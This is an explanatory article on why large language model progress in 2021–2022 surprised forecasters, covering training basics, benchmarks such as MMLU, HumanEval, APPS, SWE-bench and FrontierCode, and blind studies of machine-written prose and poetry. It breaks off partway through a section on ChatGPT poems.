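# The rapid capability gains of large language models in 2021–2022 and why researchers found them hard to forecast

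## Language models, their tests and the releases of 2020–2022

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. People can use it for many tasks, such as answering exam questions, translating sentences or writing short programs. Between 2020 and the end of 2022, these models and the image generators built with them improved faster than most researchers and professional forecasters expected. In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), Bowman, a researcher at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, observed that expert forecasts had often predicted too little progress. Explaining why the gains surprised people who build and study these systems, and why the tests written to measure them stopped being useful so quickly, requires some knowledge of how a model learns and how a test scores its output.

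### Training

A program first cuts the training text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The Gopher model from the London laboratory DeepMind had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, as Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues report in *Scaling Language Models* (2021). Given a stretch of text, the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, an estimate of how likely that token is to come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage:

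$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Training compares each prediction with the token that came next, then slightly adjusts the network's numbers, called parameters, to make that token more probable. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. GPT-3, which Brown, Mann and colleagues presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), had 175 billion parameters and processed 300 billion tokens in training.

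The loss is the model's average error at this task:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

A token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of one half and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of one in a hundred, so a lower loss means better predictions. Researchers often report the exponential of the loss, called perplexity, because it is easier to picture. On the Penn Treebank, an old collection of English text, Brown and colleagues measured a perplexity of 20.5 for GPT-3. The best earlier model that had also not been trained on that collection reached 35.8. GPT-3 was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, compared with 36 for the earlier model.

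A language model's loss is a single number that covers its predictions of grammar, spelling, dates and sums, and sums make up a tiny share of ordinary text. Rae and colleagues pointed out that next-token prediction only approximates any particular goal, because the model predicts everything in a text, including the parts nobody cares about. A small fall in loss can therefore accompany a large change in one skill or no change in it.

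Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes. In the accounting that Brown and colleagues used, the network performs one multiplication and one addition per parameter when it reads a token, and twice as many operations again when it works out how to adjust its parameters. That makes six operations per parameter per token, or

$$C \approx 6ND$$

for a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens. For GPT-3 the product is about 3.14 × 10²³ operations. Researchers still use the rule: *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies it to current models. By the figures in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Google's PaLM took 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 2022, roughly eight times as many as GPT-3.

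The formula also shows why a parameter count can mislead. A developer can use the same compute to train a large model on less text or a smaller one on more. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

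Apart from scale, very little changed from one GPT model to the next. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text; GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes. Bowman wrote that the designs of GPT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 hardly differ, while GPT-3 took roughly 20,000 times the compute of the original GPT. Scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate loss to model size, data and training compute, had predicted that the loss would keep falling, but not which skills would emerge as it fell. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the record of a workshop on GPT-3, notes that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and more text.

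### Prompting and fine-tuning

A freshly trained model only continues text. To get a translation, a user writes text that the translation would naturally complete, such as Bowman's example, "The translation of 'cat' in French is". If the user types an instruction instead, the model may write more instructions.

Few-shot prompting clarifies a request by putting a few solved examples before the real question, without changing the model's parameters. GPT-3's input held 2,048 tokens, usually enough for 10 to 100 examples. Brown and colleagues showed how much this can matter on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. Without examples, nothing in the input shows that the answer must be exactly one word that ends the sentence, so a standard language model also assigns probability to other reasonable continuations. GPT-3 got 76.2% of the passages right with no examples,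 above the earlier record of 68.0%, and 86.4% with fill-in-the-blank examples. The same format made the smallest model in the GPT-3 family almost 20% worse. A score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a better prompt may be found long after training has ended.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on narrower data, which changes the model's parameters. In 2020 it was the standard way to get a high score on any one task. Brown and colleagues identified two drawbacks. Each task needs its own dataset of thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, and the model may learn quirks of that dataset that help only on that task's test. Developers also fine-tuned models for much broader purposes. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a programming model made by training GPT models further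 on public code.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 on human judgments. Forty contractors wrote example answers to requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same request, and a separate network learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the researchers adjusted GPT-3 toward outputs that this network scored highly. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. Because contractors from this group had also shaped the training, the researchers asked people who had supplied no training data, and found about the same preference.

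### What a score means

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The state of the art is the best score reported on it by a given date. To interpret a score, readers also need the chance level, which is the score expected from blind guessing, and a human baseline, which indicates how well people do on the same questions. Two benchmarks recur in the record of these years, and they differ on all of these points.

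Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced the MMLU benchmark in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. One of the easier questions is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, …, 100, with the options 75, 76, 22 and 23. The answer is 76, but a test-taker who simply subtracts 25 from 100 will choose 75. The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A to D, and the most probable letter counts as its answer. Random guessing scores 25% on average.

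GPT-3 models with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters all scored within about a point of the 25% expected by chance. The full model, with 175 billion, scored 43.9% on average, about what a test-taker would get by knowing a quarter of the answers and guessing the rest. Its scores by subject ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry.

"Human level" on MMLU can refer to either of two very different scores. Untrained workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, scored 34.5%, which GPT-3 had already surpassed. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at 89.8% without giving the test to a group of experts. They based the estimate on the scores of test-takers at the 95th percentile of the underlying exams, and made educated guesses where they had no such data.

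*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The problems have no answer options, so guessing earns almost nothing. In one problem, the solver must count the different groups of two that Tom could choose from his six marbles, of which three are yellow and look the same and the others are red, green and blue. Two yellow marbles make one group, and the four colors can be paired in six ways, so the answer is 7. The model writes its answer in a marked box, and a program compares it with the correct one, accepting equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2.

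The human baseline for this test came from only six university students, who each had an hour to solve 20 problems without a calculator. One who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. The language models answered between 3.0% and 6.9% of problems correctly. Size seemed to help little. A GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and extra mathematical training scored 6.9%, while the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, with a few examples in its input, scored 5.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that larger models alone would raise scores much, but that judgment looked much weaker by the middle of 2022.

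A model can also score well because its training data contained the test questions or close variants of them, a problem called contamination. Many test questions are on the web, where most training text comes from. Brown and colleagues tried to delete passages that shared 13 consecutive words with a test, but a bug let some through, and training GPT-3 again would have cost too much. They instead scored the model separately on the questions with no detected overlap. On LAMBADA, where 43% of the questions overlapped with the training text, GPT-3 scored 86.0% on these clean questions and 86.4% overall. The gap was wider on PIQA, a test of everyday physical sense, where it scored 79.3% on the clean questions and 82.3% overall.

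By the time MMLU appeared, researchers already had reason to expect their tests to become outdated quickly. Models passed the human baseline on GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, about a year after its release. SuperGLUE, its harder successor, came out in 2019, and models essentially reached human level on it about a year later. Hendrycks and colleagues recounted this history when they presented MMLU, but they thought MMLU was likely to last.

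### The releases

The dates below are those of the first public announcement, which sometimes came a month or two before the technical paper.

| Date | System | Developer | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | Language model with 175 billion parameters that took on many tasks through few-shot prompting |
| January 2021 | DALL-E | OpenAI | Model with 12 billion parameters that made pictures from captions |
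| July 2021 | Codex | OpenAI | GPT model fine-tuned on public code; a version of it powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot |
| December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | Language model with 280 billion parameters, tested on 152 tasks |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT | OpenAI | GPT-3 fine-tuned on human examples and rankings to follow instructions |
| February 2022 | AlphaCode | DeepMind | Program writer that placed near the middle of the field in simulated contests |
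| March 2022 | Chinchilla | DeepMind | Smaller model than Gopher, with more training text and better results |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | Language model with 540 billion parameters |
| April 2022 | DALL-E 2 | OpenAI | Image generator with much higher resolution than DALL-E |
| May 2022 | Imagen | Google | Image generator that used a ready-trained language model to process captions |
| June 2022 | Minerva | Google | PaLM fine-tuned on mathematical and scientific text |
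| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion | Stability AI and partners | Image generator whose parameters anyone could download |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | Conversational assistant on a free public website |

Nine of the thirteen are from 2022. The list includes the image generators because the first of them, DALL-E, worked like a language model. In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) compressed each picture into a grid of 32 by 32 tokens, placed these after the caption's tokens, and trained DALL-E to predict the whole sequence one token at a time. DALL-E 2 instead turned the caption into a numerical summary of a suitable image and passed this to a diffusion model, a network that makes a picture by removing random noise step by step (*A Comprehensive Survey of Foundation Models in Medicine*, 2024).

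Access to the models varied as much as their design. When *Programming Is Hard -- Or at Least It Used to Be* (2022) reviewed AlphaCode in December 2022, it was closed to outside users, but anyone could already try ChatGPT in a browser.

### Three meanings of "hard to forecast"

People who call this progress hard to forecast may mean any of three things. One is that it is hard to predict when a model will reach a given score. Because the test and scoring rule are fixed, the error in such a forecast can be measured. Gopher scored 60.0% on MMLU in December 2021. Rae and colleagues noted that the average forecast on the prize platform Hypermind three months earlier had put that level between June 2022 and June 2023.

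Researchers also found it hard to predict which skills would appear. Someone predicting a test score knows which skill to look for, but a new skill may have no test yet. According to Bowman, OpenAI seems to have discovered GPT-3's capacity for few-shot learning on practical tasks only after training it. Chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, was discovered several months after the public had begun to use the model. Researchers call an ability emergent when it is absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and not predictable from the smaller models' scores. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) focuses on the contrast between a large model's loss, which is predictable, and its specific abilities, which are not.

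What users will do with a model depends on people as well as on the network. Ganguli and colleagues cite AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on a fine-tuned GPT-3. Players found that with the right inputs they could steer it to any topic, which gave them general access to GPT-3 through the game. Ordinary use also differed from what benchmarks measured. Ouyang and colleagues sorted the requests that customers had typed into OpenAI's test page and found that 45.6% asked for a piece of writing, 11.2% asked for ideas, and 3.5% asked for classification, a common task in academic tests. The sample excluded requests from finished commercial products, so it shows what people tried while experimenting, and paying businesses may have used the model differently.

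## Writing code: programs checked by running them

Code gives firmer evidence of progress than most kinds of writing because a computer can run a program and compare its output with the correct result. No one has to judge how well the program reads, and guesses rarely pass. Researchers had often graded generated code by its resemblance to a reference solution, using measures such as BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared by two texts. Resemblance is a poor measure of correctness, since very different programs can do the same job and one wrong character can break a program that otherwise matches the reference. When Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for Codex's programs, incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones.

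Running a program against tests shows only whether it handles the cases they cover. If no test uses an empty list, a program that crashes on empty lists can still pass. This weakness affected the coding benchmarks of 2021 and was still causing problems in 2026.

### HumanEval and pass@k

To test Codex, Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Each problem gives the model the first line of a Python function and a short description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and a computer runs the result against an average of 7.7 tests. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and GitHub already held solutions to problems from many other sources.

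The problems vary widely in difficulty. The largest Codex model wrote a correct function to add 1 to every number in a list on 90% of its tries. For summing the odd numbers in even positions, its code was correct 17% of the time. When given a function that scrambles text by rotating groups of three characters, it wrote a correct function to unscramble the text in one try out of 200.

The scores are percentages of tries because a language model picks each token partly at random, so it can write a different program every time. HumanEval's measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* programs passes all the tests. Suppose the model writes *n* programs for a problem and *c* of them pass. The number of ways to choose *k* programs from the *n* is $\binom{n}{k}$, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of those choices contain only failures. The chance that a random choice contains at least one success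 is therefore

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If 3 out of 10 programs are correct, the formula gives 1 − 7/10, or 30%, for *k* = 1. For *k* = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five programs, and 21 of them contain only incorrect programs, so the result is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

A simpler method, which takes the 30% as the model's true success rate and computes 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%, gives too low an answer on average. The 30% is only an estimate, and overestimating the failure rate raises its fifth power by more than an equal underestimate lowers it. The formula with combinations avoids this bias because it averages over every group of *k* programs, each of which is a fair trial of *k* attempts. Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem and averaged the results over the 164 problems.

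### Codex against GPT-3

With one try per problem, the largest Codex model, which had 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8% of HumanEval. GPT-3 and a GPT model the same size as Codex solved none of the problems, so size does not explain the difference. Codex had trained on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters whose training text was about 8% code, solved 11.4%. Chen and colleagues had expected Codex to benefit from GPT-3's knowledge of ordinary language. However, models trained on the code from scratch learned more slowly but did just as well in the end.

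Codex's scores rose steadily with model size, from 13.2% at 300 million parameters to 21.4% at 2.5 billion and 28.8% at 12 billion. A forecaster who looked only at GPT-3's score in 2020 would have had little reason to expect these scores a year later, because OpenAI reached them by changing the training text.

Allowing Codex 100 tries per problem instead of one raised the share it solved from 28.8% to about 70%. Chen and colleagues report 70.2% in their abstract and 72.3% in their table of results, a difference of three or four problems that does not affect the conclusion. If Codex had had the same 28.8% chance on every problem, it would have solved practically all of them in 100 tries. A score near 70% means that for more than a quarter of the problems Codex almost never wrote a correct program, and for many others it did so only occasionally. On the unscrambling problem, where its success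 rate was one in 200, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 39%.

The 100-try score applies to a user who already has tests that can pick out a working program. A programmer who accepts suggestions while typing usually has none. Chen and colleagues measured the difference using Codex-S, a version of Codex that they fine-tuned further on correct standalone functions. It solved 37.7% of the problems on one try and 77.5% when the tests picked the best of 100 programs. When the researchers instead picked the program to which the model had given the highest average probability per token, the score was 44.5%, so most of the benefit of repeated tries depended on having the tests.

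### Contest problems and AlphaCode

HumanEval problems take a few lines to solve. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021), which appeared two months before the Codex paper, presented a much harder set of 10,000 problems from contest and practice websites, with descriptions averaging 293 words. Introductory problems, such as counting the vowels in a piece of text, suit programmers with a year or two of experience. Interview problems resemble those that companies set for job candidates, and competition problems match the level of the best high-school and university contests. To get credit, a program must pass every test for its problem.

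GPT-3 solved 0.06% of the APPS test problems. GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, solved 3.9% of the introductory problems and none of the competition problems after fine-tuning on APPS. Codex did about as well as GPT-Neo with one attempt per problem and no fine-tuning on APPS. Chen and colleagues also had Codex write 1,000 programs for each problem and discarded those that failed the problem's three worked examples. When they picked one of the remaining programs for each problem, Codex solved 22.8% of introductory problems and 3.0% of competition problems.

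*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind took this method much further. DeepMind trained networks with up to 41 billion parameters on 715 gigabytes of GitHub code, then fine-tuned them on about 13,000 contest problems with correct and incorrect human solutions. For a new problem, AlphaCode can write more than a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. It varies the programs by adding randomly chosen labels to the problem, such as a difficulty rating or the name of a technique.

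AlphaCode then runs every program on the worked examples and discards those that fail, about 99% of them. On roughly a tenth of the problems, no program passes. On others, tens of thousands of programs remain, and many are wrong. In one contest problem, the program must decide whether a typist could have produced a given text by pressing backspace in place of some of the letters. The worked example has four yes-or-no answers, so a program that answered at random would have a 1 in 16 chance of matching all four.

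To choose among the remaining programs, AlphaCode uses a second network that Li and colleagues trained to generate new test inputs. It runs the programs on these inputs and groups those that give identical outputs. The largest groups are the most likely to be correct, because correct programs all give the same outputs while incorrect ones fail in different ways. AlphaCode submits one program from each group, starting with the largest, and stops after 10 submissions.

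Li and colleagues ran AlphaCode on ten recent contests from the website Codeforces, each with more than 5,000 participants. On average it placed in the top 54.3%, ranging from the top 20.9% in its best contest to the top 73.9% in its worst. Because the researchers simulated the contests, they had to estimate how long AlphaCode would have taken on each problem. Its average placing would have been the top 48.4% under the most favorable assumption about time and the top 77.2% under the least favorable. They also estimated a Codeforces rating of 1238, higher than that of 72% of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months. They suggest the rating looks better than the placings because strong competitors enter more often, so the field in any one contest is stronger than the users as a whole.

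AlphaCode's performance on Codeforces was the most convincing coding result of the period, because the problems were newer than its training data, the tests were hidden, and thousands of people had attempted the same problems. The comparison with people is still uneven, because AlphaCode generated up to a million programs per problem to choose ten to submit, and no contestant works that way.

### Wrong programs that pass

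The scores on fixed test sets are less reliable. For each of several benchmarks, Li and colleagues took 50 problems that one of their smaller models had apparently solved and checked one accepted program per problem by hand. On APPS 60% of the accepted programs were wrong, and on HumanEval 30% were. For their own benchmark, CodeContests, they generated extra tests, which raised the average from 12 to 204 per problem, and removed problems whose tests were still too weak. The share of accepted programs that were wrong fell from 62% to 4%.

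Hendrycks and colleagues had put the rate for APPS below 1%, but they used a different denominator. They examined the nearly 900 problems with only two tests and found that GPT-Neo had passed 12 of them, 8 with wrong programs. They divided the 8 by all of these problems, most of which GPT-Neo had failed. Dividing by the 12 it passed gives a rate of two-thirds, close to the later estimate. Repeated tries make the problem worse, since each extra program is another chance for a wrong one to pass. Li and colleagues drew 10,000 programs per problem when they checked APPS.

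Even so, the table shows how far APPS scores moved. The AlphaCode figure comes from *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (2022), and the figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, comes from the survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025). The systems did not all have the same number of tries.

| System | Introductory problems solved | Competition problems solved |
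|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.2% | 0% |
| GPT-Neo, fine-tuned on APPS | 3.9% | 0% |
| Codex, one try | 4.1% | 0.02% |
| Codex, one pick after filtering 1,000 programs | 22.8% | 3.0% |
| AlphaCode | 20.4% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4 with CodeChain, a method for revising programs | 71.1% | 23.3% |

Weak tests inflate all of these numbers by an unknown amount. The APPS problems and many of their solutions were also on public websites, so the later models may have trained on some of them. The order of the systems is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

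### What short problems left out

High scores on HumanEval, APPS and Codeforces problems are weak evidence of how well a model would handle many professional programming tasks. These problems specify exactly what to produce, and the programmer writes the solution from scratch. Professional programmers often have to change a large body of existing code in response to a vague request, and other people must be able to understand and maintain the result.

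Codex had trouble with longer requests, even when they were exact. Chen and colleagues built artificial problems by chaining simple steps, such as converting text to lowercase and removing every third character. Each added step cut the success rate by a factor of two to three, whereas a person who can carry out two such steps can usually carry out five. In another example, the instructions were to add 3 to *y*, subtract 4 from both *x* and *w*, and return the product of *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*. Codex left *w* unchanged and returned only *z* times *w*.

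Bugs in existing code can also make a model write worse code. Chen and colleagues found that when the prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, even if the prompt also asked for correct code. The gap between what it wrote and its best code widened as the models grew. A model trained to continue text tends to continue it at the same quality, which is a handicap in a large project with many existing bugs.

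HumanEval did not stay difficult for long. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists a later Codex model, code-davinci-002, at 47.0% with one try per problem and 92.1% with 100, and an open model fine-tuned from Meta's Code Llama at 69.5% with one try. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses HumanEval as a standard example of saturation, with the best systems scoring almost the same. OpenAI had published the problems in 2021, so part of the later rise may be due to models having seen them in training.

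### From single functions to whole projects

SWE-bench, released in 2023, came much closer to ordinary programming work. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a real report of a bug or missing feature, along with the project's code from before the report was resolved, and must change the code to resolve it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the change is then run against two groups of tests that the model has not seen. One group fails on the old code and passes if the change works, while the other checks that the rest of the project still works.

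The best models solved about 2% of SWE-bench tasks in 2023. Some of the failures occurred because tests required details that the task description never mentioned. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500, as described in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024). By February 2026 the best score on the 500 tasks was 80.9%. The two scores come from different sets of tasks, and removing faulty tasks raises scores, but that alone could not explain the rise from 2% to 80.9%.

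In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only slightly from 74.9%, and OpenAI investigated why. It chose 138 tasks that o3, one of its models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. For example, one task was to write a program that read Python's type hints. Its tests loaded a function named `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the request, so any solution that used another name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the request.

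These percentages imply a rough ceiling on scores. Faults affected 59.4% of 138 tasks, which is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound task and no faulty one would therefore score about 84%. The best score was already within three points of that.

The audit also found evidence of contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the request did not specify, and the model's written reasoning correctly identified the software release that had introduced it. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, as much as the whole field had gained in six months. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three leading models from different companies about the tasks. All three could reproduce an official fix or exact wording from a task description, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given little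 more than a task's ID number.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes its public part, which has 731 tasks in four programming languages. The best score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249.

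By those counts, between 66% and 73% of the tasks were sound, so a score of 80.3% must include successes on broken tasks. These account for at least 8 points by the lower count of broken tasks and at least 14 by the higher. Some may be good solutions that happened to match an over-strict test, and others may be incomplete solutions that passed a lax one. Because both kinds of fault were present, adding or subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the score.

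The rise from 2% to the seventies on the SWE-bench tasks is too large for faulty grading to explain, since overly strict tests lower scores. Exposure to the tasks during training probably contributed, but nobody has measured how much. The last few points gained on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, however, could come entirely from memorization or bad tests.

Testing models on new problems is one way to guard against their having seen the problems in training. LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, labels problems by date so that researchers can compare results on older and newer ones. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) used past LiveCodeBench results to predict models' scores for the following month. Predictions based on year-old results had more than twice the error of those based on month-old results. Exposure to old problems could contribute to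 this difference, but so could changes in the problems themselves.

### Code that a maintainer would accept

Even a faultless test shows only that a program works. The software company Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark on the stricter standard of whether a project's maintainers would accept the change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by the evaluation group METR in which models with high scores on the older benchmarks often wrote changes that maintainers would have rejected.

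More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the 150 tasks, each spending over 40 hours per task. They kept the requests short, so the model has to read the existing code to work out what they wanted, as a new contributor would. They also listed the faults that would make them refuse a change. A solution with any of these faults scores zero, and any other solution earns points for qualities such as readability. Some checks are ordinary tests, and others are code reviews by a language model. If the model writes its own tests, the grader runs them on the original code, where they must fail, because a test that passes on the broken code has not detected the problem.

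One task asked for a new function that prints warnings, to be used everywhere in the project. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, used the function for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was exactly right, but if somebody later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of each long warning would go there. The maintainer considered this a reason to reject the change. In June 2026 Opus 4.8 had the best score, 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

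Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on October 27, introduced harder tasks from a wider range of projects. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, a request may describe a bug in one place when the same bug exists in another, and a careful programmer would fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. A refused solution earns nothing and an accepted one earns at most full marks, so at least 45.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's solutions avoided every fault on the maintainers' lists.

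Having seen the tasks in training is a less likely explanation for these scores than for those on SWE-bench, because Cognition keeps the tasks private. The projects are public, so a model might still remember how the maintainers solved a problem, but in 80% of the tasks in version 2.0 the reference solution differs from the change the project adopted. Models can also search the web during the test, but in version 1.1, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, runs flagged for looking up a solution score zero. The scores depend on the maintainers' taste and on how a language model interprets it, and Cognition has a commercial interest in coding agents. Even so, success on nearly half of such tasks is strong evidence of an ability that Codex, which had trouble following a few chained steps, did not have.

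The new tasks also widened the gap between models that had scored closer together. On version 1.1, Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 44.2%. On version 2.0, Opus 5.5 fell by 9 points, while Kimi K3 fell by more than 26, to 17.7%. Cognition does not establish why Kimi K3 fell further. The model may be weaker at large changes and unstated requirements, or its developers may have tuned it more closely to the kind of task in the older benchmarks.

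## Prose and poetry: what blind reader studies found

Almost half of the requests that people typed into OpenAI's test page asked for a piece of writing. Researchers cannot test a story or a poem by running it, as they can with code, so they have to ask readers to measure progress in writing. In a blind study, the readers do not know which texts came from a person and which from a model.

### Telling texts apart and choosing between them

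Some studies ask readers to say whether a person or a model wrote each text. When half the texts come from each source, guessing scores 50% on average. Each answer can be marked right or wrong, but it concerns only the text's origin, which is a poor guide to quality. Readers may recognize a machine's text by its polish, or assume a careless person wrote a clumsy one. The scale also has no fixed end point. Readers who see no difference score about 50% however much the model improves after that, and if its texts seem more human than the human ones, they score below 50%.

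In other studies, readers choose the better of two texts or rate each text separately. OpenAI's contractors made this kind of judgment when they ranked answers for InstructGPT. These judgments have no correct answer, and the result depends on whose writing the model is compared with. A story might beat an amateur's and lose to a novelist's, so a model that wins 60% of comparisons with one group of writers may win far fewer with another.

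Simple programs can also fool readers. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of Czech poetry, cites earlier work on rule-based programs such as RACTER, which use no trained network. In that work, about 65% of readers could not tell whether a person or a program had written the poems. The work lacked experimental controls, but it is a reason not to treat a fooled reader as proof of a capable model.

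### News, stories and recipes

In 2020, OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-3's news writing. They gave models of different sizes the headlines and subheadings of 25 newser.com articles and had them write matching articles of about 200 words. A program picked the outputs so that nobody could choose the best ones. For each model, about 80 people in the United States judged a mixture of real and generated articles.

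Readers were right 76% of the time on articles from the smallest model, which had 125 million parameters. Accuracy was 55% for the model with 13 billion parameters and 52% for the full GPT-3. Readers reached 86% on articles from a deliberately bad model, so inattention does not explain the low scores. When the researchers tried articles of about 500 words, accuracy was again 52%, even though earlier research had found that people detect machine text better when they see more of it.

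Accuracy varied widely between articles. Readers did worst on a GPT-3 article about a split in the United Methodist Church, with only 12% of answers correct. They did best on one about the actor Joaquin Phoenix's tuxedo, which repeats "You can change your mind" three times in a row, but even then only 61% of answers were correct. GPT-3 had no access to the events behind the headlines, so a convincing article could still get the facts wrong.

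*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) compared GPT-3 with GPT-2 on stories, local news and recipes. Both models were given three human examples of each kind of text, and 780 Mechanical Turk workers each judged whether five texts were written by a human or a machine. Accuracy was 57.9% for readers who saw GPT-2's texts and 49.9% for those who saw GPT-3's. The drop was largest for stories, from 62% to 48%. One of GPT-3's stories began with a pirate who would rather be at home with his family: "He was a good pirate, a noble pirate, an honest pirate."

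Readers were no less confident when they were guessing, and chose "definitely" for about half of their answers with either model. Many relied on spelling, grammar and style, which no longer distinguished GPT-3's writing from a person's. "Usually AI has terrible grammer and messes up," one wrote. Others drew opposite conclusions from the same feature, with some taking formal language as evidence of a person and others as evidence of a machine.

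Clark and colleagues then recruited 1,170 new readers and tried three quick kinds of training. Some readers got written advice to look for repetition and factual errors, some got three practice texts with the correct answers and explanations, and the rest practiced on pairs of human and machine texts. The three practice texts worked best, but they raised accuracy only to 55%, a statistically significant improvement only when the researchers pooled all three kinds of text. A few minutes of practice is a weak test of what an experienced editor could learn to notice, but the result does rule out the idea that readers failed only because nobody had told them what to look for.

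The human texts in this study set a modest standard. The stories came from a Reddit forum with no filter for quality, so GPT-3's stories only had to read like those of an ordinary forum user.

### Selecting the best poems

A person who picks the best of a model's poems adds taste that the model may lack. Nils Köbis and Luca Mossink tested the effect of this selection in two experiments with GPT-2 poems, which *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) summarizes. *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026) notes that readers had great difficulty identifying the machine's poems when people had selected them. Readers could tell the poems from human ones when they were chosen at random.

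A person picked out the good poems from the model's output, much as tests picked out Codex's working programs. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* reports a similar result for the beauty of Japanese haiku. Readers could not tell human haiku from machine ones, and they gave the highest ratings to machine haiku in which a person had intervened.

### ChatGPT's poems and the readers who liked them

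In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in the style of ten poets, from Chaucer to the living poet Dorothea Lasky. They used the first five poems it wrote for each poet, without choosing the best ones. Smithsonian Magazine reported that 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by one poet and five imitations.

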